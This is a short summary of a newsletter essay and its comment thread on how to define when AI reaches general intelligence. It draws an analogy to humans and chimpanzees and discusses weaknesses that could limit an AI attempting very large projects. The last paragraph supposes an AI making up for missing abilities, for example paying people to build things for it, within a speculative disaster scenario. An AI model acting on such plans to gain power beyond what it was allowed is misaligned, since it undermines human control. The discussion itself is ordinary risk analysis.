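An AI could have Bostrom's six abilities and still be worse than people at many other things. AGI Friday compares saying when AI overtakes humans to naming the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, which nobody can do even though that day comes. The newsletter proposes to say that AI has reached general intelligence once people can no longer find anything they do better than it does. By that test, humans haven't clearly overtaken chimpanzees, since Ayumu may still be better than everyone at remembering nine numerals. Humans dominate chimpanzees anyway, so AI could meet the test too late for it to serve as a warning.

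In the comments, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says he expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own interests. They would learn to avoid tasks they are bad at, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system attempting something very large would run into some of its weaknesses. Easwaran thinks a disaster could still happen, but these weaknesses would make it look stranger than most people imagine.

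Such a weakness would protect people less if the AI could make up for it with another ability, as in the formula for substitutes and bottlenecks. An AI without hands could pay people to build things for it, so lacking hands may hinder it less than it hinders a dolphin. Poor judgement about when a plan is failing would be harder to make up for, because the AI would have to notice the problem before it could ask for help.
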